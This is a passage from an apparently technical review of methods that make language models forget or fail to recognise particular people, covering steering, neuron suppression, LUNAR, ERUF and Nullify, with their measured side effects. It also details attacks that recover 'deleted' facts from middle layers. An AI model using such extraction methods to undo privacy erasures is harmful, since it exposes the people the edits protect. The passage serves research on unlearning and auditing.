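Every reply began in the style of "As of my knowledge cutoff", but most then answered the question. On the wrong-answer questions, writing the opening words into the reply without changing the model's internal state produced completed refusals about as often as the push did. The push evidently determined only the first word, and the model then continued the text as it usually would.

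Questions the model originally answered correctly are the better comparison for a known person. Under the strongest push, a third of the replies to these questions became wrong. The edit was meant to cause abstention, but it produced more false answers than abstentions. At a much gentler push (0.3 times the vector's length), 87% of the replies stayed correct, 7% became wrong, and only 10% opened like a refusal.

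With a vector much longer than the residual stream, the same method made Gemma 2 2B complete its refusals on 87% of the questions it had originally got wrong. With a vector 0.92 times as long as the residual stream, the rate was 40%. Random directions produced rates of up to 20%, so disturbance alone may account for part of even the 40% rate.

These results help explain why Brzezinka's steering was so effective. It acted at every position as the model wrote its reply, so the model had less opportunity to recover after the first word. The models and directions also differ, and nobody has compared brief and sustained steering on the same people.

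Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers in Kazei's experiments. Claude agreed with all its grades in a check of 30 answers, but a stricter grader with web access agreed less often, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Ablating 200 latents in Qwen3.6-27B

Ablating familiarity latents directly can also make a model invent answers. Vicentino first steered the best single latent in Qwen3.6-27B, which did not improve the model's refusals, and then ablated the top 200, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The result differed from that of ablating random latents by 4 to 8 standard deviations, which would normally suggest that the edit had targeted the right mechanism.

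Vicentino then had Claude judge whether the answers were true.

| Answers about known entities | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Remainder | 30% | 23% |

The rest is presumably mostly abstentions and hedges. If so, ablating the latents made the model decline less often, even though it no longer gave any correct answers. Vicentino calls this induced confabulation. The edit would look like a complete success by the usual measure of forgetting, which is a fall in correct answers.

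One possible reason is that the ablation weakened the model's recall of facts along with the familiarity signal, and the model's tendency to decline was too weak to make it abstain. Another is that some of the 200 latents mark names as unknown, so removing them also removed a cause of abstention. It is hard to say more because, before any edit, only 8% of the model's answers about entities that counted as known were right, which left few correct answers that could turn into inventions.

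### Which outcome to expect

The model is most likely to abstain cleanly when fine-tuning has already strongly trained it to decline questions about unfamiliar people and the edit stays active throughout the reply. Gemma-4-12B met both conditions. Clean abstention is probably also more likely when the model has little information about the person. This would help private individuals, but none of these studies tested them separately.

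The model hedges when its tendency to decline is about as strong as its tendency to answer, as with Claude's "Hypothetical". An instruction to answer briefly may make hedges more common. A correct answer is likely when the person is very famous, the question is easy or the edit is too weak. It is also the more likely result if the edit changes only the start of the reply, since Qwen3-1.7B still correctly answered half of the questions it had originally got right after it was forced to begin with a disclaimer.

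A model invents a biography only if it tends to answer rather than abstain and the edit weakens the true answer. Base models and chat models that never decline are the obvious risks, but the wrong edit can also make a cautious model invent a biography. Raising familiarity did this in Gemma-4-12B, and the Karpathy case suggests that removing only the facts could too.

An invented biography can be worse for its subject than the original answer. A model's statements about a famous person are often true and already public, whereas an invention adds a false claim about an identifiable person in the same confident style. If the model samples its replies, it may give one user a false profession and another a false criminal record, so the person can't compile a list of errors to correct. A private person also has fewer public sources to contradict these claims. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar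 Holmen shows how serious such an invention can be, although no edit caused it. An edit made in response to an erasure request could create a new problem under the GDPR's accuracy principle.

The comparison is less clear when the original answer was true but private. If a model that used to give out someone's home address now makes one up, that person may be safer, but the false address could belong to somebody else.

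## Can the effect be confined to one person?

Because the familiarity latents are shared across all entities, an engineer who wants the model to treat only Michael Jordan as unknown needs another way to single him out. The engineer could use a trigger that switches on the edit when he comes up, find a part of the network that responds only to him, or train the model on examples about him.

### Switching the edit on for one name

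The simplest trigger is ordinary software that searches each prompt for "Michael Jordan" and steers the model only when it finds the name. None of the familiarity experiments tested this, but conversations without the name would be unaffected.

A text search would make predictable errors. It can't distinguish the basketball player Michael Jordan from the statistician of the same name, and it would miss questions about the player that don't name him.

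The effect is harder to confine when a prompt names several people. Brzezinka's steering acted at every position while Gemma-4-12B wrote its reply. If a user asked whether Jordan or his teammate Scottie Pippen was taller, the steering would probably make the model treat Pippen as unknown too. Che and Li's exchange in Llama 3.1 8B changed only one token in one layer, so it should be easier to confine to a single name. These are inferences, because neither experiment used questions about two people.

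### A signature for each person

A trigger inside the network could respond to the person instead of the spelling of the name. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) built one as part of their Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), described in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They aimed to make models forget particular people, so their work is a direct test of forgetting.

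The researchers turned 604 facts about eleven musical acts, including Beyoncé, Eminem and Queen, into 5,824 prompts. The prompts ask the model to state a fact, confirm it, explain it or accept a false version of it. For each act, they recorded MLP activations, averaged them over each prompt's tokens and put them on a common scale. The act's signature is a class-mean direction, which is the average for prompts about that act minus the average for other prompts, mostly about the other ten. Since all eleven acts are famous, the subtraction should largely cancel out familiarity and leave what distinguishes each act from the rest.

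ERUF then removes the signature through a gate. Let $v$ be the signature scaled to length one, and let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the current state's score along $v$ exceeds its usual value. The edit is

$$h^{\text{new}} = h - g(z)\,(v \cdot h)\,v, \qquad g(z) = \sigma\bigl(k(z - \tau)\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state, $\tau$ is the threshold, $k$ is the gain (how sharply the gate opens) and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When $g$ is 1, this is plain projection. When $g$ is 0, the state doesn't change.

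Suppose the gain is 4 and the threshold is 2. A state with $z = 3$ gives $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, so the gate removes 98% of the component along the signature. A state with $z = 1$ gives $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$, and the gate removes only 2%. ERUF's default gate opens later and more gradually:

| $z$ | Removed with gain 4, threshold 2 | Removed with gain 1.6, threshold 3 (ERUF's default) |
|---|---|---|
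| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99% | 83% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% |

A higher threshold should cause fewer false alarms. If scores on unrelated text followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would exceed 2, but only 0.13% would exceed 3.

The gate is extra code that runs alongside the model, so Mahmood and colleagues used it to produce training data for a permanent edit. Whenever the gate opened, they saved the prompt, the reply with the gate active and the original model's factual reply. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to prefer the gated reply. Further terms in the training penalise the original facts and the person's name, and keep the model close to its original behaviour on unrelated prompts. The penalty on the name is

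$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p_t(\text{name})\bigr)$$

where $p_t(\text{name})$ is the total probability of tokens from the name at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A probability of 50% costs 0.69 and a probability of 1% costs 0.01.

The finished adapter acts on every prompt, whoever the prompt is about, because it has no gate. Whether it also suppresses the model's recognition of other people depends on what it learned in training.

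### How well ERUF suppressed its targets

Mahmood and colleagues used two main measures. Name leakage is the share of replies that contain the target's name. Early token mass is the probability the model gives to words associated with the target during the first ten tokens of a reply, divided by the same probability in the original model. A value below 1 means the associations weakened.

| Model | Name leakage | Early token mass |
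|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.4% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3B | 0.0% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.0% | 6.19 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.03 |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 |

ERUF worked in the top five models and failed in the bottom five. In four of the failures, the name nearly disappeared from the replies, but the model assigned associated words more probability than before. Size explains part of the pattern, since only the larger Qwen models succeeded, but Mistral 3B also succeeded while Llama 3B failed. The gate settings also matter. When the researchers changed both the gain and the threshold to 2.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, early token mass rose from 0.06 to 9.8, averaged over two runs of each setting.

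Neither measure distinguishes between declining to answer and making up facts. A reply that described Beyoncé as a Canadian architect without naming her would contain few words associated with her, so it would count as a success. The training also directly penalises the name and the original facts, which makes low scores on similar prompts less surprising.

Indirect prompts are therefore a better test. Mahmood and colleagues ran 1,474 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B that used aliases, descriptions, quiz clues, other languages and pressure to answer. They counted a target as recovered if the reply contained an alias or at least 15% of the associated keywords, or if the model gave associated tokens at least 2% of the probability. The recovery rate fell from 63.89% to 20.15%. For direct requests for a profile, it fell from 77% to 13%, but it was still 33% for prompts in other languages and 34% under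 pressure to answer.

On separate prompts that left out the target's usual name, the share of replies containing an alias fell from 31% to 7%. ERUF therefore covers many questions that a text search would miss.

Results were less favourable on an existing benchmark, RWKU, which Mahmood and colleagues could use to test only four of their targets. The overlap between replies and reference answers fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on ordinary questions, and from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank questions. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 0.90 to 0.80.

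### People whom ERUF did not target

The main experiments targeted all eleven acts together, so they can't show whether ERUF could suppress recognition of Beyoncé without affecting Kanye West. Mahmood and colleagues concede that ERUF can also suppress recognition of related musicians who weren't targeted, but they give no figures.

In another experiment, they made Llama 3.1 8B forget Ariana Grande, Barack Obama, Beyoncé, Muhammad Ali and Stephen Hawking, then added five more people. Between the two stages, they measured how often the model still named the second five, whom it was not yet supposed to forget.

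| Person not yet targeted | Named before any edit | Named after the model forgot the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie | 83% | 33% |
| Gordon Ramsay | 83% | 50% |
| Steve Jobs | 67% | 50% |
| Kanye West | 83% | 67% |
| Taylor Swift | 83% | 83% |

The average fell from 80% to 57%. The drop was smallest for the two musicians, although two of the forgotten people were also musicians, so similarity to the targets doesn't explain the damage here. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six prompts per person, so the numbers are rough. The paper's appendix describes the second group's mention rate as already near zero at this stage. This conflicts with the table and, if correct, would mean more harm to bystanders.

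General ability suffered less. Six of eight standard benchmarks changed by about half a point or less, while BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) fell by 4.5 points and SocialIQA (social reasoning) by 3.9. The model's internal states also moved 5.9 times as far on prompts about the targets as on unrelated prompts. But unrelated prompts are an easy test, because prompts about a person's colleagues are more likely to involve the directions that the edit removes.

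### One neuron for one person

An engineer could look for a single neuron that responds to the person instead of building a signature from many neurons. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has a "grandmother cell", a neuron for one particular person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looks for the equivalent in language models and calls such neurons entity cells.

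Their prompts keep the name and change the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the name token and standardised its activation against 399 general prompts, which gives a value $z$ for each neuron and prompt. A neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{\bigl(\text{mean}(z)\bigr)^2}{\text{std}(z)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell. This score rewards a strong and steady response to Trump, but it doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other politicians. The evidence that a cell is specific has to come from changing it.

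The researchers searched the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for cells corresponding to 200 popular entities. For 99% of the entities, the top cell was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. These cells therefore act while the model is still identifying who the name refers to, earlier than the familiarity latents, which are clearest in the middle layers of other models.

To suppress a neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers down to −3. At −3, an activation of 10 becomes −30, well below the 0 that would switch the neuron off. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the unedited model's result and 0 is its result when the question names someone it has never seen. The score for Obama fell to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

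Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automatic check that recall about the entity fell sharply without general damage to the model. Among the 48 entries classed as people (a category that includes Thor and Krishna), 26 passed. Michael Jackson and Will Smith were among them, but George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali were not. Even among very famous people, the method fails for nearly half, and nobody has tried it on private individuals.

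Yona and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They replaced the name in each question with "X", set the model's internal state at that position to an average over many entities, and activated one neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat inflated, because they counted an answer as recovered if its first token was among the model's five most likely, and they used the best of nine activation strengths for each entity. Still, activating one neuron in an early layer is often enough for the model to recall facts about a person whose name is absent.

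Entity cells also respond to different written forms of the same name. Most misspelled or rephrased versions of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell. The acronym and full name of the FBI also shared a top cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. A text search would need a separate entry for each version.

Most of the good evidence comes from one model. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression check. Results in other model families were weaker:

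| Model | Passed the suppression check, of 200 | Of those, passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing the target's cell also lowered recall about the control entity. In Qwen3-8B, which is in the same family as the main model, the effects on Obama and Trump were noisy enough that the researchers used London and Paris as their example instead.

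The suppression tests measured the probability of the right answer, not what the model wrote instead. A base model tends not to abstain, and Yona and colleagues note that the edited model continued its text fluently, so it probably made something up about Obama.

### Training the model to decline chosen questions

Training can define the target with a list of questions, called the forget set, without a trigger or a special neuron. The method in *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that many chat models already decline some questions. It changes a model so that questions in the forget set produce internal states like those of questions the model declines.

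The method needs a reference set of questions that the model declines to answer. One such set contains harmful requests. The other contains 200 questions about countries, creatures, laws and other things that don't exist, and the unedited model responds to these by apologizing and saying it can't help. The second set is closer to the aim of treating a person as unknown, because models normally refuse harmful requests on safety grounds.

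LUNAR first computes the difference between average MLP outputs in a chosen layer:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{reference}}(a) - \text{mean}_{\text{forget}}(a)$$

It then retrains only the last matrix of that MLP layer. The target output is $a + r$ for forget questions and the original $a$ for retained questions. Shen and colleagues chose the layer by testing which one produced replies that resembled a statement of inability rather than a warning about danger or ethics.

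Close colleagues are hard to protect because the matrix $W$ is linear. If $h_1$ is its input for a question about Jordan and $h_2$ its input for one about Pippen, the two outputs differ by $W(h_1 - h_2)$. When the inputs are nearly equal, $W$ must greatly amplify the small difference between them to send Jordan to the declining region and leave Pippen in place. Training encourages this only if the retained questions include some like those about Pippen.

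Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR mainly on two collections of invented facts, which they first taught to the models. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors, and PISTOL has questions about contracts between fictitious parties. They scored replies by word overlap with the correct answers, which should be 0 on forget questions and 1 on retained ones. Their deviation score is the distance from that ideal:

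$$100 \times \sqrt{\text{overlap}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{overlap}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

Overlaps of 0.05 and 0.94, for example, would give a score of 7.8. On PISTOL, LUNAR scored 7.8 in Llama 2 7B, 6.3 in Gemma 7B and 5.9 in Qwen2 7B, while the best competing methods scored between 22 and 25. On TOFU, it scored between 13 and 15.

They also tried removing facts the models had learned in pre-training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. With invented things as the reference, overlap on the forgotten fact was 0 in all three models, and overlap on retained facts was 0.99 in Llama 2, 0.98 in Qwen2 and 0.86 in Gemma. Each test removed a single fact, which is much easier to isolate than everything a model can recall about Shakespeare.

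### LUNAR in other groups' tests

LUNAR did much worse when Mahmood and colleagues tried it on their eleven musical acts in Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model named the target in 56% of replies in one comparison and 73% in another. Its perplexity on unrelated text, which measures how poorly it predicts the words, rose by 33%. But these results come from single runs by the developers of a competing method. LUNAR works by shifting the model's internal states, and in the comparison with 73% leakage the shifts were too small to show in the reported figures, so the edit may hardly have taken effect in that run.

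*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also promotes a competing method, but it reports more about the effects on other people. When LUNAR removed 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama 2 7B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.93 to 0.60 for real authors, and from 0.98 to 0.53 for the 180 fictitious authors the model was supposed to keep.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the fairest outside test of LUNAR, because LUNAR's first author took part and the team ran each experiment three times. They measured forget quality, the p-value from a statistical test that compares the edited model with one trained without the forgotten data. Values near 1 mean that the test found no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, LUNAR scored 0.62 when it removed 1% of TOFU, 0.54 at 5% and 0.16 at 10%. The 5% score had a standard deviation of 0.41,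 so it varied widely between runs.

The PISTOL experiment with LUNAR comes closest to testing whether a model can forget one person without forgetting their colleagues. The aim was to make the model forget one sales contract between two companies but remember the other contracts in which those companies appear. LUNAR preserved most of the other knowledge, but its forget quality was only 0.08 in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

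That is compatible with Shen and colleagues' excellent scores on the same collection, because the two measures differ. An abstention gets a perfect score on word overlap, but forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, and retrained models often guess. When Kim and colleagues asked for the name of a forgotten author, the retrained model invented one, whereas LUNAR's model replied that the name was not provided. A person who wants the model to admit ignorance might prefer LUNAR's reply.

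### Sparing retained questions

LUNAR's training only encourages the model to answer retained questions as before. Zhai and colleagues tried to build this protection into the edit itself with Nullify, which uses steering instead of training.

To find the direction, they take each forget question and add either the memorised answer or a statement like "I don't know". The difference between the average internal states gives a vector $r$ that points from abstention towards answering. Nullify then reads the state $h$ at the last token of a new prompt and adds a correction at every token of the prompt, in ten layers:

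$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,\Delta P h$$

Here $P$ is a projector that removes the directions retained questions use most, and $\Delta$ is a matrix fitted to map what remains of a forget question to $r$. Because $\alpha$ is $-2$, the model is pushed towards abstention.

Suppose states have only two numbers, and every retained question has a state along $(1, 0)$, such as $(5, 0)$. The projector sets the first number to zero, which leaves $(0, 0)$, so the correction is zero. A question about Jordan has the state $(3, 4)$. The projector leaves $(0, 4)$, and $\Delta$ turns this into $r$. If a question about Pippen has the state $(4, 3)$, the projector leaves $(0, 3)$, so that question gets three-quarters of the correction meant for Jordan.

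The engineer could add questions about Pippen to the retained set, but in two dimensions that would leave no direction in which to act on Jordan. A real model has much more room, with thousands of dimensions, but the same trade-off applies. People who resemble the target are protected only if the retained set includes similar questions.

Nullify had a forget quality of 0.58 on the split that removes 20 TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B. Overlap fell from 0.93 to 0.92 on real authors and from 0.98 to 0.95 on the 180 retained authors. The retained authors are the easiest to leave unaffected, because Zhai and colleagues used that set to build the projector. On the same split, ERUF had a forget quality of 0.99 in a single run, with the same overall score for retained knowledge.

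The projector provides much of the protection for retained knowledge. When the researchers removed it, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.62 to 0.36 even at the weakest intervention, and to 0.01 at a stronger one. The protection was weaker in Qwen3-8B, where overlap on the retained authors dropped from 1.00 to 0.80.

A model edited with Nullify also often abstains. When asked whether the fictitious author Moshe Ben-David had won any awards, the edited model replied that the given text did not provide this information. But suppression was incomplete, since 25% of its replies to plain questions about authors it was meant to forget still contained the correct answer, compared with 98% before the edit and 9% for a retrained model.

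### Namesakes, relatives and colleagues

The invented authors in TOFU make side effects easy to measure, but unlike many real people, they typically have no famous team-mate or sibling elsewhere in the data. Good scores on retained authors are therefore weak evidence about whether an edit aimed at Michael Jordan would also change the model's answers about Scottie Pippen.

No experiment directly tested two people with the same name. In the map of entity cells, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, so suppressing the neuron for one entity in a pair could affect the other. But some names that share a word have different cells, such as Muhammad and Muhammad Ali, or New York and New York City. ERUF averages activations over the whole prompt, so it might distinguish the two Michael Jordans when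 a question mentions basketball or statistics, but probably not when a user asks only who Michael Jordan is.

Relatives, who often share a surname and many facts, also went untested. "Michelle Obama" and "Barack Obama" end with the same word, and the model reads and changes Barack's cell at that word. It is also unclear what the model should say about one spouse's marriage when the other spouse is hidden. If the retained questions include "Who is Michelle Obama's husband?", the edit must preserve the fact of their marriage for that question but remove it when a user asks about Barack's wife.

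The evidence about colleagues is better, and mostly discouraging. ERUF suppressed related musicians. LUNAR damaged recall about real authors in Zhai et al.'s test but removed little in Kim et al.'s contract test. Nullify spared real authors in Llama 2, but those authors had no connection to the fictitious targets.

### Familiarity, identity or the answer

These methods change different steps between a name and a reply, and few of them act on familiarity itself.

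| Method | What picks out the person | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity steering with a name trigger (untested) | A text search | Familiarity |
| Entity cells | One early neuron | Identity |
| ERUF | A signature, then training examples | Identity in the gated version, and also the answer after training |
| LUNAR with invented things as the reference | A list of questions | Mainly how unfamiliar the question looks |
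| LUNAR with harmful requests as the reference | A list of questions | The tendency to refuse |
| Nullify | How the question differs from retained ones | The choice between answering and abstaining |

The classification of LUNAR is partly a guess. Moving a question about Shakespeare towards questions about imaginary countries should lower its familiarity, but the difference between the two averages also includes topic, wording and how likely the model is to apologise. Suppressing an entity cell might lower familiarity too, because a model that can't identify the person named may treat the name as unfamiliar. None of these studies measured a familiarity latent or probe after the edit. Measuring either one for the target and a dozen of the target's colleagues would show whether a method had made one person unfamiliar or had only changed the model's answers about that person.

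## Are the person's attributes still inside the model?

A model may still contain the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball even when it responds that it has no record of him. The order in which the layers run gives good reason to think it does, at least when the edit is a steering vector.

### The argument from layer order

In Gemma 2 2B, MLP layers start adding attributes to the name token well before layer 13. The two published familiarity latents are in layers 13 and 15, and the heads that carry attributes to the answer are in layers 18 and 20. An engineer who steers at layer 15 therefore intervenes after the MLP layers have added at least some of the attributes and before those heads carry them to the answer.

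Part of this argument is certain. A layer can't affect the layers before it, so while the model processes the prompt, every internal state below the edit is the same as in the unedited model. The weights are the same too. Even at the edited layer, adding a vector destroys nothing. Suppose a linear probe picks out basketball players by checking whether $w \cdot x + b$ is positive at the name token. After steering, it computes

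$$w \cdot (x + \alpha d) + b = w \cdot x + (b + \alpha\, w \cdot d)$$

Steering changes the probe's output only by a constant, $\alpha\, w \cdot d$. Once the engineer subtracts it, the probe gives the same answer about every person as before, apart from rounding errors. Projection removes a little more, because the probe can no longer use the component along $d$, but that is one direction out of 2,304.

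This fits the drop in attention to steered names that Ferrando and colleagues measured. That drop would stop later heads from collecting an attribute but would not remove the attribute from the model.

Attributes added after the edit are less certain to survive. MLP layers 16 and 17 also act on the name token, and after strong steering their input is mostly the steering vector. If one of them normally adds Jordan's teams, it may now add nothing, or something unrelated. Attributes added before layer 15 would survive, but the attention results don't show how many are added later. An edit of natural size should disturb these layers less, so the argument that the attributes remain is stronger for Che and Li's exchanges than for the published steering.

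The argument fails for edits that act early. Orthogonalising the weights against a direction changes every layer from the first onwards, so the model may never add some attributes to the name token. Suppressing an entity cell in the first six layers may have the same effect. The entity-cell experiments suggest that the facts are still in the weights even then, since activating a single neuron often brought back facts about a person whose name was missing from the prompt.

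None of the familiarity experiments described so far edited the model's recognition of named people and then checked whether their attributes were still inside the model. The argument from layer order gives a prediction for such a test, but the closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of edits.

### Training a probe without teaching it the fact

The most common test is a linear probe on the name token. The main risk is that the probe may learn the fact itself instead of reading it from the model. Gemma 2 2B represents each token as a vector of 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labels on up to 2,305 people if their vectors are affinely independent. If the training set includes Jordan, the probe can memorise that his vector goes with "basketball". Its success would then show only that Jordan's vector still differs from other people's.

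The remedy is to train the probe on other athletes and test it on Jordan. If it still detects "basketball" after the edit, the attribute is probably present at his name, in a form the model also uses for other players. But the probe may be responding to a cue in the name itself, such as its nationality, so it should also be tested on similar names that the model has no facts about.

If a probe fails, the attribute may still be present at another token or layer. The edit may also have shifted the states so that the probe's constant is wrong, as in the equation above. Retraining the probe on edited states of other people would rule out the second explanation.

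### Reading the middle layers with the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens avoids training altogether. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses after its last layer to score every possible next token:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, x^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

If "basketball" has a high probability at layer 20 but not in the final output, the answer was present partway through the model and later layers suppressed it. The method involves no training, so it can't have learned the fact itself. But "basketball" is a likely continuation of "plays the sport of" for almost any name, so this test needs a comparison with an unknown player too. If the word ranks no higher for Jordan than for the unknown player, the result isn't evidence that the model still represents his sport.

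If applying the output matrix to a layer's activations doesn't reveal the person's attributes, that is only weak evidence that they are absent, especially in early layers. The matrix is trained on vectors from the end of the network, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form.

### Copying the state and forcing a choice

An engineer can also use the model itself to check whether the attributes remain. They copy the state at "Jordan" from the edited run over a placeholder name in a prompt such as "X plays the sport of", then run the rest of that prompt without the edit. If the model answers "basketball", its unedited later layers can use what the edited state contains. Gottesman and Geva's copying experiment used a similar principle to restore accuracy that fine-tuning had damaged.

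The insertion layer matters because the copied state also identifies the person. If the engineer inserts it early, the unedited MLP layers may look Jordan up again. That would show that the weights still hold the fact and that the state still identifies him, but not that the attribute survived at the name token. Inserting the state just before layers 18 and 20 leaves fewer layers that could do a new lookup. The copied state also contains the steering vector, which may lower attention in the new prompt too, so failing to recover the attribute is weak evidence that it is gone unless the engineer subtracts the vector first.

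A forced-choice test doesn't need access to the name token. The engineer asks which sport Jordan plays, offers basketball, tennis, golf and hockey as options A to D, and compares only the probabilities of those four letters. The model can't abstain, because the comparison ignores every other reply. If it picks the right option for far more than 25% of a group of known people, and more often than it does for unknown people with similar names, information about the known people is reaching the answer.

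If the model does no better than chance on a forced-choice test, the attributes may still be at the name token, with no attention head collecting them. The argument from layer order predicts this pattern for strong steering, so chance performance can't show whether steering deleted the attributes or only stopped attention heads from collecting them.

### "Deleted" facts in GPT-J

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens to give one of the first clear demonstrations that deleted facts can leave traces. They deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, using ROME (layer 6) and MEMIT (layers 5 to 7), two editing methods that rewrite MLP weights in early layers. They chose only facts that GPT-J could state correctly before the edit, 587 from one dataset and 454 from another, each with a one-token answer. The standard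 edit trained the model to output "dummy" instead.

Each attack tried to recover a deleted answer by collecting up to 20 candidate words, and it succeeded if the answer was among them. One attack took the most probable words in several middle layers. Another took the words whose probability rose or fell most sharply from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer often appeared in the middle layers and then disappeared. A third sampled the model's replies to paraphrased questions, without using its internal states.

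With ROME on the first dataset, the attacks on internal states recovered up to 38% of the deleted facts and the paraphrases recovered 29%. With MEMIT on the second dataset, reading the middle layers recovered 89%. Some of these successes may be luck, since the attacks had twenty guesses and some questions have few possible answers, such as those about countries. But a single guess succeeded up to 18% of the time.

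Training the model to give a specific false answer could leave the true one very easy to extract. With ROME, the true answer was among the 20 candidates for 99% of the facts in the first dataset. An edited model that invents a profession for somebody may therefore still have the real one in its middle layers.

Patil and colleagues also tried a defence that makes the next-word predictions from every middle layer as uncertain as possible. It cut the share of facts recovered from internal states to about 2%, but paraphrased questions still recovered 28% of the facts in the first dataset and 19% in the second.

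These attacks read the states from which GPT-J predicts the next word, not the states at the name token, so they show that an answer can get most of the way through the network without appearing in the reply. ROME and MEMIT also edit layers where researchers think the model stores facts. If traces of a fact survive those edits, they should be more likely to survive a familiarity edit, which doesn't change those weights. This is an inference, because the two kinds of edit may suppress the answer at different points.

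### Later audits of unlearned models

More recently, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger method, training a small decoder for each layer to write out a full answer from that layer's states. The decoders were tested on models that had unlearned invented authors (TOFU), news articles or hazardous biology. In one example, the question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005, from all three.

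They also proved that such a gap is possible. Let $S$ be the secret answer, $R$ the last internal state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Suppose the answer moves $R$ along some direction by an amount $\mu_S$, on top of random noise with variance $\tau^2$. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly a step in that direction changes the scores of different tokens. If it raises every score equally, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model's output doesn't change at all. The information about $S$ in the state and in the output then satisfies

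$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $N(\mu_S)$ is a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ follows a bell curve. With a variance of 3, noise of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the state holds at least 0.69 nats, or one bit, while the output reveals at most 0.0003 nats. The theorem shows that a model can hide an answer this thoroughly, but only experiments can show whether unlearning produces such models.

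In the experiments, the decoders generally recovered more than the models' own replies revealed. They recovered substantially more from the model treated with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal states on questions it is meant to forget towards a random direction, than from the other models. Yet RMU had appeared to forget the most on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6% and 42.5% for two competitors. Earlier linear probes had also found little. These results suggest that forced-choice tests can miss knowledge a model still holds.

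The risk described above applies to these decoders. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained them on 80% of the forget questions and tested them on the other 20%. They describe splitting the data by question rather than by author, so a decoder tested on one fact about an author may have trained on several others. They don't describe comparing the results with those from a model that never saw the facts, so some of the apparent recovery could be good guessing by a well-trained decoder.

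*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about RMU. It compares five methods on TOFU and estimates how much information about the forgotten data remains in the model's internal states. In a Llama model, a gradient-based method left 0.41 bits and RMU left 0.08, the lowest of the five. The estimate measures whether the states reveal that some data belonged to the forget set, rather than whether an answer can be recovered, and the data also differ. A low score on one of these tests evidently doesn't guarantee a low score on another.

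There is also evidence that some unlearning changes more than the output. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models more often recalled facts with many connections to their other knowledge (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The researchers report that this relationship reversed afterwards, and argue from a further experiment that unlearning had acted on the structure of the knowledge. Their methods retrain the weights, however, so the result gives no reason to expect steering to do the same.

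### The Geometry of Ignorance

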